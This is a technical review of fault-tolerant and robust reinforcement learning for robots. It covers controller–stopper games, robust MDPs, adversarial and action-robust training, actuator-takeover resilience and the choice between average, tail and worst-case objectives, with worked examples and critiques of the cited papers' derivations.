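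If running fast were the machine's only option, J(x) would fall to 3.8. The adversary would then wait in x and stop the machine in y, where a failure does the most damage.

A controller that can shut itself down safely has some protection against this. In Feng and Guo's game the controller can also stop, with a payoff g₁(s), and the one-step value becomes

max{ min{ value of continuing, G(s) }, g₁(s) }

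If the controller could park in y for a payoff of 5, the value of y would rise from 2 to 5. Mguni's game is the special case in which g₁ is so low that the controller never parks.

Feng and Guo's discount factor can also depend on the state, so their model can include both an attack on one part and random breakdowns of the whole machine. If the breakdown hazard h depends only on the state and no reward follows a breakdown, the discount factor is γ(1 − h(s)).

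### A free attack comes immediately

The adversary can always stop the part at the first step, so J(s) ≤ G(s) in every state. The intact machine's value in the game is therefore never higher than the broken machine's, however well the intact machine works. This result holds because the model lets the adversary stop the part without penalty and with certain success.

In the actuator example, the two values are equal. An intact robot can limit itself to the actions it would still have after the failure, so continuing is worth at least G(s). The adversary therefore gains nothing by waiting, and stopping immediately is optimal in every state. Substituting J = G into the operator T confirms this, because the result is again G.

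In the earlier example of a walking robot with random failures, G was 70 and fast walking had a value of 80.1. Against the adversary, the value is 70, and it would still be 70 if the robot could walk ten times as fast before the failure.

Until the adversary stops the robot, the controller's optimal strategy is to choose the action with the highest r(s,a) + γ E G(s′), as if the part were certain to fail at the next step. For the walker, this means walking fast, which has a value of 1 + 0.99 × 70 = 70.3, rather than slowly, which has a value of 70.1. Mguni's approach is useful on machines for which breaking down is much worse in some states than in others, because the same rule steers the controller away from the worse states.

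However, a robot that limps from the start is also guaranteed 70. If nothing fails, the fast walker earns 100 and the limping robot earns 70, but both policies are optimal under the max–min objective because it doesn't reward good performance without failures. Penalizing the adversary for each stop, or limiting how many it can make, gives the controller an incentive to use the vulnerable part.

The equality J = G depends on the remaining actions having the same effects and rewards before and after the failure. It may not hold if a breakdown brings a benefit that the intact machine can't obtain, such as an early repair. An adversary may also gain by waiting if the controller is still learning. In the two-state example, the controller that ran fast made a mistake that an adversary could exploit by waiting, so an adversary trained alongside an imperfect policy won't necessarily attack at the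 first step.

### The link to optimal stopping

The mathematics of this game predates its use for machine failures. In an optimal stopping problem, one person watches a random process and decides when to end it. For example, an investor chooses when to sell an asset. Dynkin studied a version, now called a Dynkin game, in which either of two players can stop the process but neither can steer it. *On the saddle point of a zero-sum stopper vs. singular-controller game* (2024) credits Maitra and Sudderth with the seminal work on controller–stopper games in discrete time, and Karatzas and Sudderth with the extension to continuous time. Mguni adds to this work by interpreting the stop as a component failure and trying to learn the solution by simulation.

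He also proves that solving the game solves a robust form of optimal stopping, in which an investor who doesn't trust any single model of the market chooses when to sell to get the best result under the worst price movements. Here the stopper is the investor, whom the method is meant to help, and the controller represents the worst-case market.

Turning one problem into the other requires reversing the sign of every payoff. Mguni writes both problems with the same R and G, which can't be right. In state y of the example, an adversary that wants the controller to do badly stops immediately and leaves it with 2. An investor who wants a high payoff would refuse 2 in y, since waiting one step earns 2 and then allows a sale at 12 in x, worth 12.8 in total. Once the signs are reversed, minimising the controller's best return is the same as maximising the investor's worst return, and the two stopping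 rules are the same.

*Optimal stopping under adverse nonlinear expectation and related games* (2012) treats a much more general version of this problem, in which the controller picks a whole probability model from a permitted set. An optimal stopping time exists under general conditions. If a further compactness condition holds, a worst model also exists, and neither side can improve by changing only its own choice.

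### Learning the value from simulation

For most machines the states are too numerous to list. Mguni therefore approximates the value of continuing by a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s), where φ(s) might contain a robot's joint angles and their squares. After each simulated step from s to s′, the program adjusts the weights:

w ← w + α φ(s) [ maxₐ r(s,a) + γ min{ w·φ(s′), G(s′) } − w·φ(s) ]

The bracket is the difference between a new estimate of the value and the old one, and α sets the size of the correction. The minimum represents the adversary, which takes the lower of G(s′) and the estimated value of continuing from s′. The simulator doesn't have to carry out the stop, so a single run can continue past states where the adversary would have ended it.

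Mguni's printed rule uses the discount factor γ in place of α. This is probably a notation error, because the usual convergence proofs for such rules require corrections that shrink over time.

He gives a limit on the error from using features. Let d be the distance between the true value of continuing and the closest function that the features can represent, and let e be the distance between the true value and the function that the algorithm learns. Distances are again mean squares weighted by how often the machine visits each state. By Pythagoras's theorem, e² is d² plus the squared distance between the learned function and the closest one. The contraction property limits that last distance to γe, so e² ≤ d² + γ²e², and

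e ≤ d / √(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9, the learned function is at most 2.3 times as far from the true function as the best available one, which is at distance d. The bound on the resulting loss in the game is much weaker, at 2d / [(1 − γ)√(1 − γ²)]. This is 46d for γ = 0.9 and about 1,400d for γ = 0.99, so the bound guarantees very little for a long task.

A more serious problem is that the update maximises only the immediate reward. The next state s′ results from the action the machine actually took, which may not be the one with the highest reward. Suppose the machine in the two-state example runs slowly while it learns. The update combines the reward of 2 for running fast with the next state reached by running slowly, so the machine learns a value of 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8 for x, which is more than any action is worth. The machine also can't learn from this rule that running slowly is better, because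 running fast always has the higher immediate reward.

The update is correct if actions don't affect the next state, as in ordinary optimal stopping. Mguni's proof closely follows a 1999 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy for an uncontrolled process. The error limits also apply in this case, but they don't extend to a controller that changes where the machine goes, which is the purpose of fault-tolerant control.

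Learning a value for each action as well as each state corrects the rule:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ min{ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), G(s′) } − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward for the action the machine took. This is Q-learning, a standard algorithm, with the next state's value capped at G(s′). In the example it converges to 12.3 for slow, 3.8 for fast and 12.8 for the only action in y. Capping these at G gives the correct game values, 12 for x and 2 for y. The contraction property guarantees convergence if every state and action has a separate table entry, the machine keeps trying every action in every state, and the corrections shrink at a suitable rate. Replacing the table with a neural network removes this guarantee, as it does for ordinary Q-learning.

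Both rules need G(s′) at every step, even though the simulated machine never fails. A designer can set a fixed penalty for a total stoppage, but for a lost actuator the program first has to train a policy on the damaged machine and estimate its value. If this estimate of G is wrong by at most 1 in every state, the value of the game is also wrong by at most 1, because the adversary stops only once and taking the minimum doesn't enlarge the error.

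One of Mguni's supporting lemmas is also false as stated. It claims that adding a constant to all values raises the operator's output by the same constant. In the example, adding 10 to both values should then raise the output for x from 12 to 22, but the cap keeps it at 12. Even without a cap, discounting would reduce the increase to 9. The main theorem still holds, because the contraction property is enough to prove that value iteration converges.

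The paper's definition of the worst-case problem is sound once the proofs have been repaired. The paper reports no experiments and gives no evidence that the learning rule helps a robot survive a failure.

### Continuous time

Mguni's *Fault-Tolerant Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Time* adapts the game to machines whose state changes in continuous time. The state follows a drift that the controller can alter, with continuous random noise and occasional sudden jumps. A control u changes the drift by Mᵀu and has a cost of ½uᵀRu, where the matrix M describes how the controls act on the machine and R sets the size of the cost. There is also a running cost f, and if the machine stops in state x, a final amount K(x) replaces G.

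A partial differential equation replaces the one-step equation. While the game continues, the value function ψ satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. When ψ meets K, the adversary stops. Mguni combines the two conditions as

min{ −∂ψ/∂t − (Aψ + f), ψ − K } = 0

where Aψ describes how the value changes on average as the state moves under the best control. Mathematicians call this an obstacle problem, because K acts as a barrier that ψ can touch but not cross.

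The signs in the paper conflict. In its stated objective, the controller maximises and the adversary minimises, so ψ could never exceed K, but the equation requires ψ to be at least K. The equation fits if f and K are costs, which the controller tries to reduce and the adversary tries to raise. The adversary then waits while ψ is greater than K and stops the part once they are equal. The best control is −R⁻¹M∇ψ, where ∇ψ is the slope of the value function. It pushes the machine towards states with lower future cost, and pushes harder where control adds less to the cost.

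Solving such an equation on a grid becomes impractical for machines with many joints. Path-integral methods avoid the grid by simulating many random trajectories and averaging their costs. They use the Feynman–Kac formula, which expresses the solution of a linear equation as an average of this kind. Control makes the equation nonlinear, because the best u depends on the slope of ψ and substituting it leaves a squared slope in the equation. The usual remedy is to assume that control has a low cost in exactly those directions where the noise is strong. A change of variables then makes the equation linear. This assumption often fails in practice, and Mguni aims to avoid it with a nonlinear version of Feynman–Kac.

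However, the final formula averages costs over trajectories with the control switched off. Because it leaves out the squared slope, it estimates the cost of doing nothing, which can be much higher than the optimal cost. For example, suppose a point starts at 0 and moves at random with unit noise until a fixed end time, when it incurs a cost of 10 if it is below 0 and nothing otherwise. Half of the uncontrolled trajectories end below 0, so their average cost is 5. With a control cost of ½u² per unit of time, the best controller has an expected total cost of −ln(½ + ½e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.69.

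Computing the average is also circular, because the program needs the adversary's stopping rule to know where each trajectory ends, and that rule depends on the value function the program is estimating. A working method would have to build the rule backwards from the end time or improve it over repeated rounds. Mguni tests neither approach, since this paper also has no experiments.

The same paper clearly explains why a controller can act as a hostile market. Girsanov's theorem shows that changing the drift of a noisy process has the same effect as changing the probabilities of its trajectories. The quadratic penalty on control then becomes a penalty for moving far from the original model. An investor who fears that the model is wrong therefore faces an opponent that can distort it but is penalized more for larger distortions.

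Continuous time also makes it harder to say what each player knows when it acts. *On the Multi-Dimensional Controller and Stopper Games* (2010) considers a controller that can see the stopper's decision before responding. The stopper may then do better with a strategy that sets a different stopping time for each possible action by the controller than with a single stopping time. In *Feedback Stopping Rules in Path-Dependent Controller-Stopper Games*, Perninge (2026) objects that such a strategy is unrealistic in most applications, because the stopper would have to observe the control in real time or the controller would have to announce its plans to an opponent.

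Perninge proves that the stopper doesn't need this information. In a game with a fixed time limit, it does equally well by watching only the state and stopping the first time the value of the game equals the payoff for stopping. The result holds even if the motion depends on the machine's whole history and the noise vanishes in some directions. Hiding a robot's motor commands therefore offers no protection in the worst case, because an attacker who can see how the robot moves and has worked out the value function can do as much damage as one who also reads every command.

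## How fault tolerance differs from standard robust reinforcement learning

Robust reinforcement learning trains a controller to do well even when the real machine differs from the simulator, often by letting an adversary choose the difference. A dead motor is one such difference, and the controller–stopper game is also a worst-case problem. Fault tolerance and robust reinforcement learning coincide if the state includes the mode, which is the list of parts that still work. Standard robust models leave the mode out, and the differences they describe are then quite unlike a broken part.

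### Robust MDPs and rectangularity

An ordinary Markov decision process has one transition law P, which gives the probability of each next state. A robust MDP has a set 𝒫 of possible laws, and the controller maximises its return under the worst of them:

max_π min_{P∈𝒫} E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The set might contain every law within some distance of an estimate from data, or every law that a payload between 0 and 5 kg could produce.

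The difficulty of the problem depends on the shape of this set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls a set s-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition law in each state independently of its choices in other states. The payload set isn't s-rectangular, because a robot that carries 5 kg in one state carries 5 kg in all of them.

With a rectangular set, finding the worst case for a fixed policy π is an ordinary MDP seen from the adversary's side. Its "action" in state s is a law from 𝒫ₛ, the set of laws allowed there, and the worst-case value satisfies

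V(s) = min_{P∈𝒫ₛ} Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

Value iteration solves this equation, and each sweep multiplies the largest possible error by γ. Against a fixed policy, the adversary gains nothing by changing its choice between visits to the same state, because an MDP always has a best policy that depends only on the current state. The worst single law therefore does as much harm as an adversary that chooses again at every step.

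Without rectangularity, the worst case can be hard to compute even for a fixed policy. Grand-Clément proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. The best policy may also need to remember the past, even when the set contains only two laws. These difficulties make rectangular sets attractive even when they describe the machine inaccurately.

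### Training against an opponent that pushes

Deep reinforcement learning rarely works with explicit sets of transition laws. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) instead treats every modelling error as an extra force on the robot. A second neural network learns to apply the forces that most reduce the controller's reward, and the controller learns to withstand them. The forces vary with the robot's state. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they depend on whether the foot is in the air or on the ground.

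In principle, training against an adversary that applies disturbances covers a dead motor, because a dead motor is equivalent to a working motor plus an extra torque that exactly cancels it. To produce that torque, the adversary would have to act at the joint, with the motor's full strength, for as long as the fault lasts. But an adversary that strong can also drive the joint the wrong way.

According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), a strong adversary can learn faster than the controller, which makes the disturbances too aggressive and training unstable. Later methods add stability conditions from control theory, which need extra tuning, or restrict the adversary to changing the controller's actions.

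Robustness to one kind of disturbance may not carry over to another. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) tested finished policies against random action noise and against a new adversary trained to defeat each policy. Training with a single adversary protected fairly well against the noise. Training with a group of adversaries, and updating only the most harmful ones each round, protected better against the new adversaries. Updating the whole group worked badly, even against the worst adversary in that group.

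### Two models of unreliable actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two models in which the adversary interferes with actions. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP, the adversary's action replaces the controller's with probability α. If π is the controller's policy and π̄ the adversary's, the machine follows

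π_mix(a|s) = (1 − α) π(a|s) + α π̄(a|s)

The best achievable value is

V(s) = (1 − α) maxₐ Q(s,a) + α min_b Q(s,b), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E V(s′)

Only one of the two actions takes effect at each step, so the maximum and the minimum can be computed separately. The controller takes the action with the highest Q. An optimal policy therefore needs no randomness, and the value is the same whichever side commits first. The adversary still influences the controller through V(s′), which is lower in states where an override would do great harm.

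In the noisy action-robust MDP, both actions take effect at once, and the machine executes the blend

(1 − α)a + αā

where a is the controller's action and ā the adversary's. Randomness can now help. In an example from the paper, a machine has one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. If the controller always plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and the reward is (1 − 2α)². If the controller instead plays 1 or −1 on a coin flip, the adversary can't oppose both, and the average reward is at least (1 − α)². With α = 0.1 that is 0.81 instead of 0.64, and with α = 0.5 it is 0.25 instead of nothing.

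The probabilistic model is a special case of the robust MDP. From the controller's side, action a leads from s to s′ with probability

(1 − α) P(s′|s,a) + α Σ_b π̄(b|s) P(s′|s,b)

Each adversary policy gives one such law, and the set of laws is rectangular because the adversary can choose its behaviour separately in each state. The rewards mix in the same way. The formula in the paper takes the minimum over laws and rewards separately, which would let the adversary combine one action's low reward with another's harmful transition. The equivalence holds if the same adversary action determines both the reward and the transition.

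Tessler and colleagues solve the probabilistic model by repeatedly computing the controller's best response to the current adversary, then moving the adversary a fraction η of the way towards the most harmful action in each state. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by 1 − η + γη, which is 0.99 for γ = 0.99 and η = 1. The proof of this doesn't extend to the noisy model, because there the adversary's best action depends on what the controller does at the same moment. They still use the same method for it, as a heuristic.

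### Experiments with action-robust training

For robots, Tessler and colleagues built both models on DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their value. They added a third network for the adversary. In the probabilistic version, the critic averages the values of the controller's and the adversary's next actions, weighting the controller's by 1 − α and the adversary's by α.

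They tuned the settings on Hopper in the MuJoCo physics simulator, trying values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 and 2 to 20 controller updates per adversary update. They trained each setting five times and tested each final policy for 100 episodes, with no adversary but with body masses not used in training. The probabilistic model did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy model showed no clear pattern, and small changes in its settings could change its performance radically.

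With α fixed at 0.1, they then trained both models on other simulated robots. On most of them, both did better than plain DDPG, whether random actions replaced some of the robot's own or nothing disturbed it. The main exception was a pole-balancing task, where the probabilistic model did worse than plain DDPG, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the task to be learnable.

The gain without disturbances may partly come from better exploration. The probabilistic model improved on DDPG only if the adversary also interfered during data collection, and this interference provided enough variety for the controller to learn well without added noise. Giving the adversary more updates than the controller made the results worse, although in theory the order of optimisation doesn't matter for the probabilistic model.

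Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, found much weaker results for the two models. Their own adversary adds a perturbation δ to the action, and no component of δ can exceed a limit ε. They don't train a separate adversary network. A second critic estimates the return under the worst future perturbations:

Q_adv(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ min_{‖δ‖≤ε} Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ]

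Here a′ is the action the policy would take in s′. The program finds the worst δ by following the critic's gradient. The policy then maximises a weighted mix of the ordinary and worst-case estimates. When the two estimates would change the policy's parameters in opposite directions, the program removes the conflicting part of each update.

The table gives average returns with no attack and under the strongest attack Nie and colleagues tried, which uses a critic trained against each policy. TD3 is a later refinement of DDPG. For the action-robust models, the table shows whichever of the two scored higher.

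| Robot | Attack | TD3 | Tessler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | none | 5,548 | 705 | 6,228 |
| Ant | strongest | 719 | 56 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d | none | 3,953 | 2,616 | 4,725 |
| Walker2d | strongest | 740 | 1,070 | 1,172 |
| Hopper | none | 3,155 | 2,865 | 3,618 |
| Hopper | strongest | 621 | 806 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | none | 9,745 | 1,461 | 12,088 |
| HalfCheetah | strongest | 2,941 | 676 | 3,228 |

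The older models protected Walker2d and Hopper against the strongest attack better than TD3 did, but their nominal performance was lower. On Ant and HalfCheetah they hardly learned the task. Nie and colleagues attribute this to training the controller and its attacker at the same time. Tuning could also explain part of the gap, since Nie and colleagues chose the settings for their own method task by task, whereas the 2019 settings came from Hopper alone.

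Neither set of experiments tests a dead motor. A direct comparison would train one controller on overrides or perturbations and another on dead joints, with the same robot and the same amount of training, then cut power to the same joint at the same moment in each test.

### Fault tolerance as a robust MDP

Adding the mode to the state turns fault tolerance into a robust MDP with a rectangular set. Take a machine with one vulnerable part. Each physical state s now appears twice, once with the part working and once with it dead. While the part works, the machine moves from s to s′ as usual, and the adversary decides whether the part is still working on arrival. Once the part is dead, the adversary has no more choices and the part stays dead. If V(s) is the value of continuing with a working part and G(s) the post-failure value, then

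V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ E min[ V(s′), G(s′) ] }

This is the same controller–stopper game, written from the moment after the adversary has let the machine continue. If a machine has twelve motors and at most one can fail, the minimum is over V and twelve post-failure values, one for each motor.

The same construction connects attacks with random failures. Suppose the adversary can only choose the probability that the part fails at each step, up to a limit h. If the intact machine is worth at least as much as the damaged one in every state, the adversary always chooses h, and the problem becomes random failure with a constant hazard rate h. A designer who knows only that a motor's hazard rate is at most 2% per step can therefore plan for the worst case by assuming it is exactly 2%.

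*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can replace the controller's action only with one from a permitted set, which can depend on the state. The paper shows that, for a fixed controller, finding the best attack is itself an MDP, so standard algorithms can compute or learn it. To describe a dead knee, the permitted set would contain only the controller's action with the knee's command set to zero. If the attacker can choose which joint to disable, it can pick a different one at each step unless the state records which joint is already dead, because the state is the only information carried between steps.

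The mode makes the problem larger, which matters for learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, study tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. To come within ε of the best worst-case return in the probabilistic model, for small ε, their algorithm needs about

SAH³/ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs just as many in the worst case, so planning for overrides makes learning essentially no slower. General algorithms for two-player games need more by a factor of A or H². The algorithm works by keeping an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every value, and the gap between them limits how far the current policy can be from the best one.

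The bound grows in proportion to S. For twelve motors, including the mode multiplies S by 13 if at most one motor can fail, and by 4,096 if any combination can. In the second case, a method with this bound would need thousands of times as many episodes. A neural network can share what it learns between modes, which the bound doesn't take into account, but it is still tempting to leave the mode out.

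The equations above also assume that the controller can see which part has failed. In a related setting, where attackers can falsify what the controller observes, McMahan and colleagues prove that the best defence is NP-hard even to approximate. Without such attacks, they can efficiently compute the best defence among those that use only the current state.

### Overrides that don't last

Liu and colleagues list actuator failures, noise and limited power among the causes of unreliable actions. The probabilistic model suits brief glitches much better than failures, because overrides occur independently at each step, whereas a dead motor stays dead for the rest of the run. If the override probability α is 0.01 per step, the probability of ten overrides in a row is 10⁻²⁰. Kyon's controller issues 50 commands a second, so ten steps last a fifth of a second. An interruption of that length would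 happen about once in 60 billion years of walking. With α = 0.1, as in the MuJoCo experiments, it would happen about once in seven years.

Raising α doesn't help. Ten overrides in a row would have a 50% chance only if α were about 0.93, and the controller would then hardly ever carry out its own actions.

Two models can affect the same share of steps on average but pose different problems. In an episode of 1,000 steps, overrides with α = 0.01 affect about ten scattered steps. A motor that fails at a random moment in 2% of episodes is also unavailable for 1% of all steps on average. But in those episodes, the robot has to finish without the motor. A policy can handle scattered overrides by keeping the robot balanced through each bad step, without learning to walk with a disabled leg.

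The optimal policy in the probabilistic model can't change its gait after a failure either, because it depends only on the state. A past override doesn't make another more likely, so the best response is to continue as before. *Taming the Adversary* similarly judges action-robust models to be better suited to uncertain actions than to persistent changes in the dynamics.

### Perturbations of the wrong size

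The noisy model can represent a lasting fault because the adversary acts at every step, but it gives the adversary the wrong amount of power. Suppose each joint's command lies between −1 and 1. When the controller commands 1 and the adversary commands −1, the joint receives 1 − 2α, so the adversary can cancel a full command only if α is at least 0.5.

With α = 0.1, the joint still receives 0.8 of a full command, so the knee never goes limp when the robot is pushing hardest. The adversary can cancel a command a only if |a| is at most α/(1 − α), which is about 0.11 here. Nie and colleagues similarly trained with perturbation limits between 0.1 and 0.3, which leave at least 0.7 of a full command on the same scale. A dead motor would need a limit of 1.

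Setting α to 0.5 goes too far the other way. The adversary can then cancel the command to every joint, freezing a twelve-joint robot completely. It can also reverse smaller commands. If the controller commands 0.2 and the adversary commands −1, the joint receives −0.4. A dead joint produces no torque whatever the command, while its neighbours continue to work. No value of α reproduces that, and a large α would train the controller for something far worse than the fault it will meet.

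Multiplying one joint's command by zero, as in Kyon's training, represents the fault exactly. But the multiplier has to stay at zero from one step to the next, so it is part of the mode.

### A different part at every step

Even an adversary that can only disable parts is too strong if it can choose new ones in every state. Suppose a two-legged robot alternates between standing on its left leg and on its right. It earns 1 for each step in which the supporting knee works and 0 if that knee is disabled. It can also stand still and earn 0.3 per step, whichever knee is disabled. The discount factor is 0.9, and the robot begins on its left leg.

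Walking earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7, if the left knee is dead, and about 5.3 if the right knee is dead. Standing still earns 3, so the robot should walk under either fault.

A rectangular adversary disables the knee of whichever leg the robot is standing on. Walking then yields zero return, and the best policy is to stand still. Using this model reduces the return by at least 1.7 in order to protect the robot against a fault that moves back and forth between the knees, which cannot happen when a single part breaks.

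The set of real faults contains just two transition laws, "left knee dead everywhere" and "right knee dead everywhere". This set isn't rectangular, so memory can be useful, and Grand-Clément shows that two laws are enough for this. Suppose the robot can also hop on one leg and earn 0.8 per step if that leg's knee works. It can hop on its left leg once and switch to the right if the left gives way. In the worst case it loses one step and then earns 0.8 per step for ever, a discounted total of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If an adversary could move the fault at each step, the first stumble wouldn't help the robot choose which leg to use next.

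Evaluating a fixed policy can be as easy in the non-rectangular problem as in the rectangular one. If any one of twelve motors could fail, a designer can find the policy's worst case by simulating it under each failure. Finding the best policy is harder, because the policy may have to infer from its own history which fault has occurred.

### A test for surviving takeover

Standard robust methods are poorly suited to hijacked parts for a different reason. In *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems*, Bouvier, Xu and Ornik (2021) point out that classical robust control assumes disturbances that are much smaller than the controls and that the controller can't observe. A hijacked actuator can push as hard as a working one, and a sensor on it may let the controller observe its output. They call a target resiliently reachable if, for any inputs the hijacked actuators produce, some control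 still brings the system there.

For linear systems, a designer can use Bouvier and Ornik's method to calculate the remaining forces before training. If no force remains in a direction the task requires, no learned policy can guarantee success. *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2020) uses this idea at the design stage to choose actuators so that the system can withstand losing one or more of them. It then constructs the control law and applies the theory to a model of a fighter jet.

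A system that passes may still become much slower, so Bouvier and colleagues compare the shortest time to a target before and after the loss of control. Suppose a cart's velocity is the sum of three motor commands, each between −1 and 1. As with the three thrusters, losing control of one motor cuts the cart's guaranteed speed from 3 to 1, so a trip can take three times as long. The cart needs four motors to ensure that a takeover of one at most doubles the time, but only two if the motor goes dead instead.

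The slowdown is smaller when the motors set acceleration instead of velocity. *Quantitative Resilience of Generalized Integrators* (2021) extends the measure to such systems. For a craft that starts and ends at rest, travel time is inversely proportional to the square root of acceleration, so a drop in guaranteed acceleration from 3 to 1 makes the trip only about 1.7 times as long.

The noisy action-robust model can represent an adversary that hijacks a fraction α of many identical motors driving the same joint, since the average command is then (1 − α)a + αā. The guaranteed authority falls to 1 − 2α of the original and reaches zero when half the motors are hijacked. Training with α = 0.1 therefore corresponds to hijacking one motor in ten at every joint. Most robots have only one motor per joint, so hijacking a single knee corresponds to α = 1 at that knee and α = 0 everywhere else.

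The two theories differ in what the controller can observe. Tessler and colleagues assume that neither side sees the other's current action, while in the resilience results the controller can respond to the hijacked input. In the squared-reward example, a controller that can see the adversary's action pushes in the same direction and earns at least (1 − α)². A controller that can't see it has to choose its direction by coin flip to do as well on average. A sensor on each actuator can therefore replace randomisation, provided the attacker can't falsify its readings.

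The test applies only approximately to a walking robot, because its dynamics change abruptly every time a foot touches or leaves the ground. A quadruped with a hijacked knee might have enough control authority when all four feet are on the ground but too little in mid-stride. A linear test of the standing robot would miss this, so a designer would have to simulate takeovers at different points in the gait.

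## Choosing what to optimise: average, tail or worst case

To specify how a controller should behave, the designer has to choose an objective as well as a model of failure. The objective turns the possible outcomes of a policy into a single number to maximise.

Suppose a vehicle can take either of two routes, and its drive may fail on the way. Route 1 is a shortcut that gives a reward of 10 if the drive works and −10 if it fails. Route 2 is longer but passes a repair shop, so it gives 8 if the drive works and 4 if it fails. The drive fails with probability p on either route.

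### The same choice under four objectives

Expected return weights each outcome by its probability, so the designer needs to know p, the probability that the drive fails on a trip. Route 1 earns 10 − 20p on average and route 2 earns 8 − 4p, so route 1 is better when p is below 1/8. If the drive fails on 5% of trips, route 1 averages 9 and route 2 averages 7.8.

A designer who worries more about bad trips can maximise the mean of the worst outcomes (conditional value at risk). With p = 0.05, the worst tenth of trips on either route is half failures and half ordinary trips. Its mean is 0 on route 1 and 6 on route 2, so route 2 is better by this measure.

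The worst case does not depend on how likely a failure is. It is −10 on route 1 and 4 on route 2, so a controller optimising for it would choose route 2 even if the drive failed only once in a million trips.

The fourth objective keeps the adversary but adds an activation cost for each failure it causes, so it attacks only if the damage exceeds that cost. A failure reduces the controller's reward by 20 on route 1 and by 4 on route 2. If the activation cost is between 4 and 20, the adversary attacks on route 1 but not on route 2, so the controller takes route 2 and earns 8. If the activation cost is above 20, the adversary never attacks and route 1 is better. Alternatively, the designer can give the adversary a budget that caps the number of failures it may cause.

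| Objective (p = 0.05, activation cost 10) | Route 1 | Route 2 | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 9 | 7.8 | 1 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Worst case | −10 | 4 | 2 |
| Worst case with activation cost | −10 | 8 | 2 |

Mguni notes that risk measures such as conditional value at risk make policies more cautious, either by penalising uncertain actions or by assuming a more pessimistic model of the world. The second description is exact in this example, because as long as failures are rarer than one trip in ten, the mean of the worst tenth equals the ordinary average with ten times the failure rate. This gives 10 − 20(10p) for one route and 8 − 4(10p) for the other, so the better route changes at p = 1/80 instead of 1/8.

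The tail objective also depends on what counts as one outcome. If a mechanic repairs the drive after every trip and failures are independent, the worst tenth of 100-trip periods average about nine failures each. Over such a period, route 1 earns about 818 and route 2 about 764, so a designer who worries about bad periods rather than bad trips should choose route 1.

If the adversary is penalised for each fault it activates, the controller's choices can depend on whether it gains what the adversary loses. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains teams against an adversary with such a penalty, and its training algorithm leaves the team's reward unchanged. In a zero-sum game, the controller would gain the amount of the penalty. With a penalty of 19, route 1 under attack would then be worth −10 + 19 = 9, and the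 controller would prefer it to route 2 even though its drive fails on route 1 every time. The equation in the paper's convergence proof does add the penalty amount to the team's value, so the proof fits the zero-sum version better than it fits the algorithm.

### The cost of caution

Critics of worst-case training say that it makes controllers too cautious. In the example, always taking route 2 costs 2 per trip when nothing fails. Mguni and colleagues, citing earlier work, make this criticism of adversaries that are active at every step. Their own method becomes that kind of training as the activation cost falls to zero. The returns they report come from tests with injected malfunctions, so they don't measure how much performance is lost to caution when nothing fails.

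The action-robust experiments give mixed evidence. The same two models raised nominal performance on most robots in tests by Tessler and colleagues but lowered it in tests by Nie and colleagues.

With perfect optimisation, training for nominal return would already give the highest possible nominal return, so the gains from robust objectives must come from better training. Some of the losses may also come from failed training rather than caution, since a robot that never learned to walk can have the same low return as one that learned to stand still for safety. None of these experiments disabled a part, so it is still unknown how much nominal performance a controller loses by being cautious about dead motors.

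Activation costs, which penalise the adversary for attacking, address part of the criticism. Without a penalty, the walking robot from the earlier examples could do no better than limp from the start, for a return of 70. If the penalty is larger than the 30 that limping takes off the robot's return, the adversary never attacks and fast walking earns 100, so the objective now rewards nominal performance.

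However, an activation cost filters failures by how much harm they do, not by how likely they are. With a cost of 10, the controller avoids route 1 even if the drive fails only once in a million trips. The method prevents excessive caution about minor faults but not about rare, disastrous ones.

If a budget limits how many failures the adversary may cause, the worst-case choice again depends on how often failures happen. Suppose the vehicle makes ten trips, with a repair after each, and the adversary may cause one failure. Taking route 1 every time guarantees a total of 80, and taking route 2 guarantees 76. With two failures, the totals are 60 and 72. The break-even point is one failure in eight trips, the same as when optimising the average.

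The best route can also change along the way. If the adversary hasn't used its one failure after three trips, seven trips remain and route 2 becomes the better choice. Mguni and colleagues therefore include the adversary's remaining failure budget in the state. A controller that observes this budget could learn to take risks once it reaches zero. Because a real drive can always fail again, a designer may prefer to show the budget only to the adversary.

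### Setting the rate, the price and the budget

A designer who optimises the average may not need a precise failure rate. In the example, it is enough to know whether p is above or below 1/8, and 23 trips in a row without a failure would show with 95% confidence that it is below. The tail objective needs more data because its threshold is 1/80, and showing that p is below that takes 239 trips in a row without a failure. The designer can choose the size of the tail based on how far off the estimated rate might be. If the true rate could be ten times the estimate, optimising for the worst tenth is reasonable.

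Tessler and colleagues tuned their override probability for performance, so it is a training setting unrelated to how often anything fails. They also suggest letting the probability vary with the state, which could represent a motor that is more likely to fail under load.

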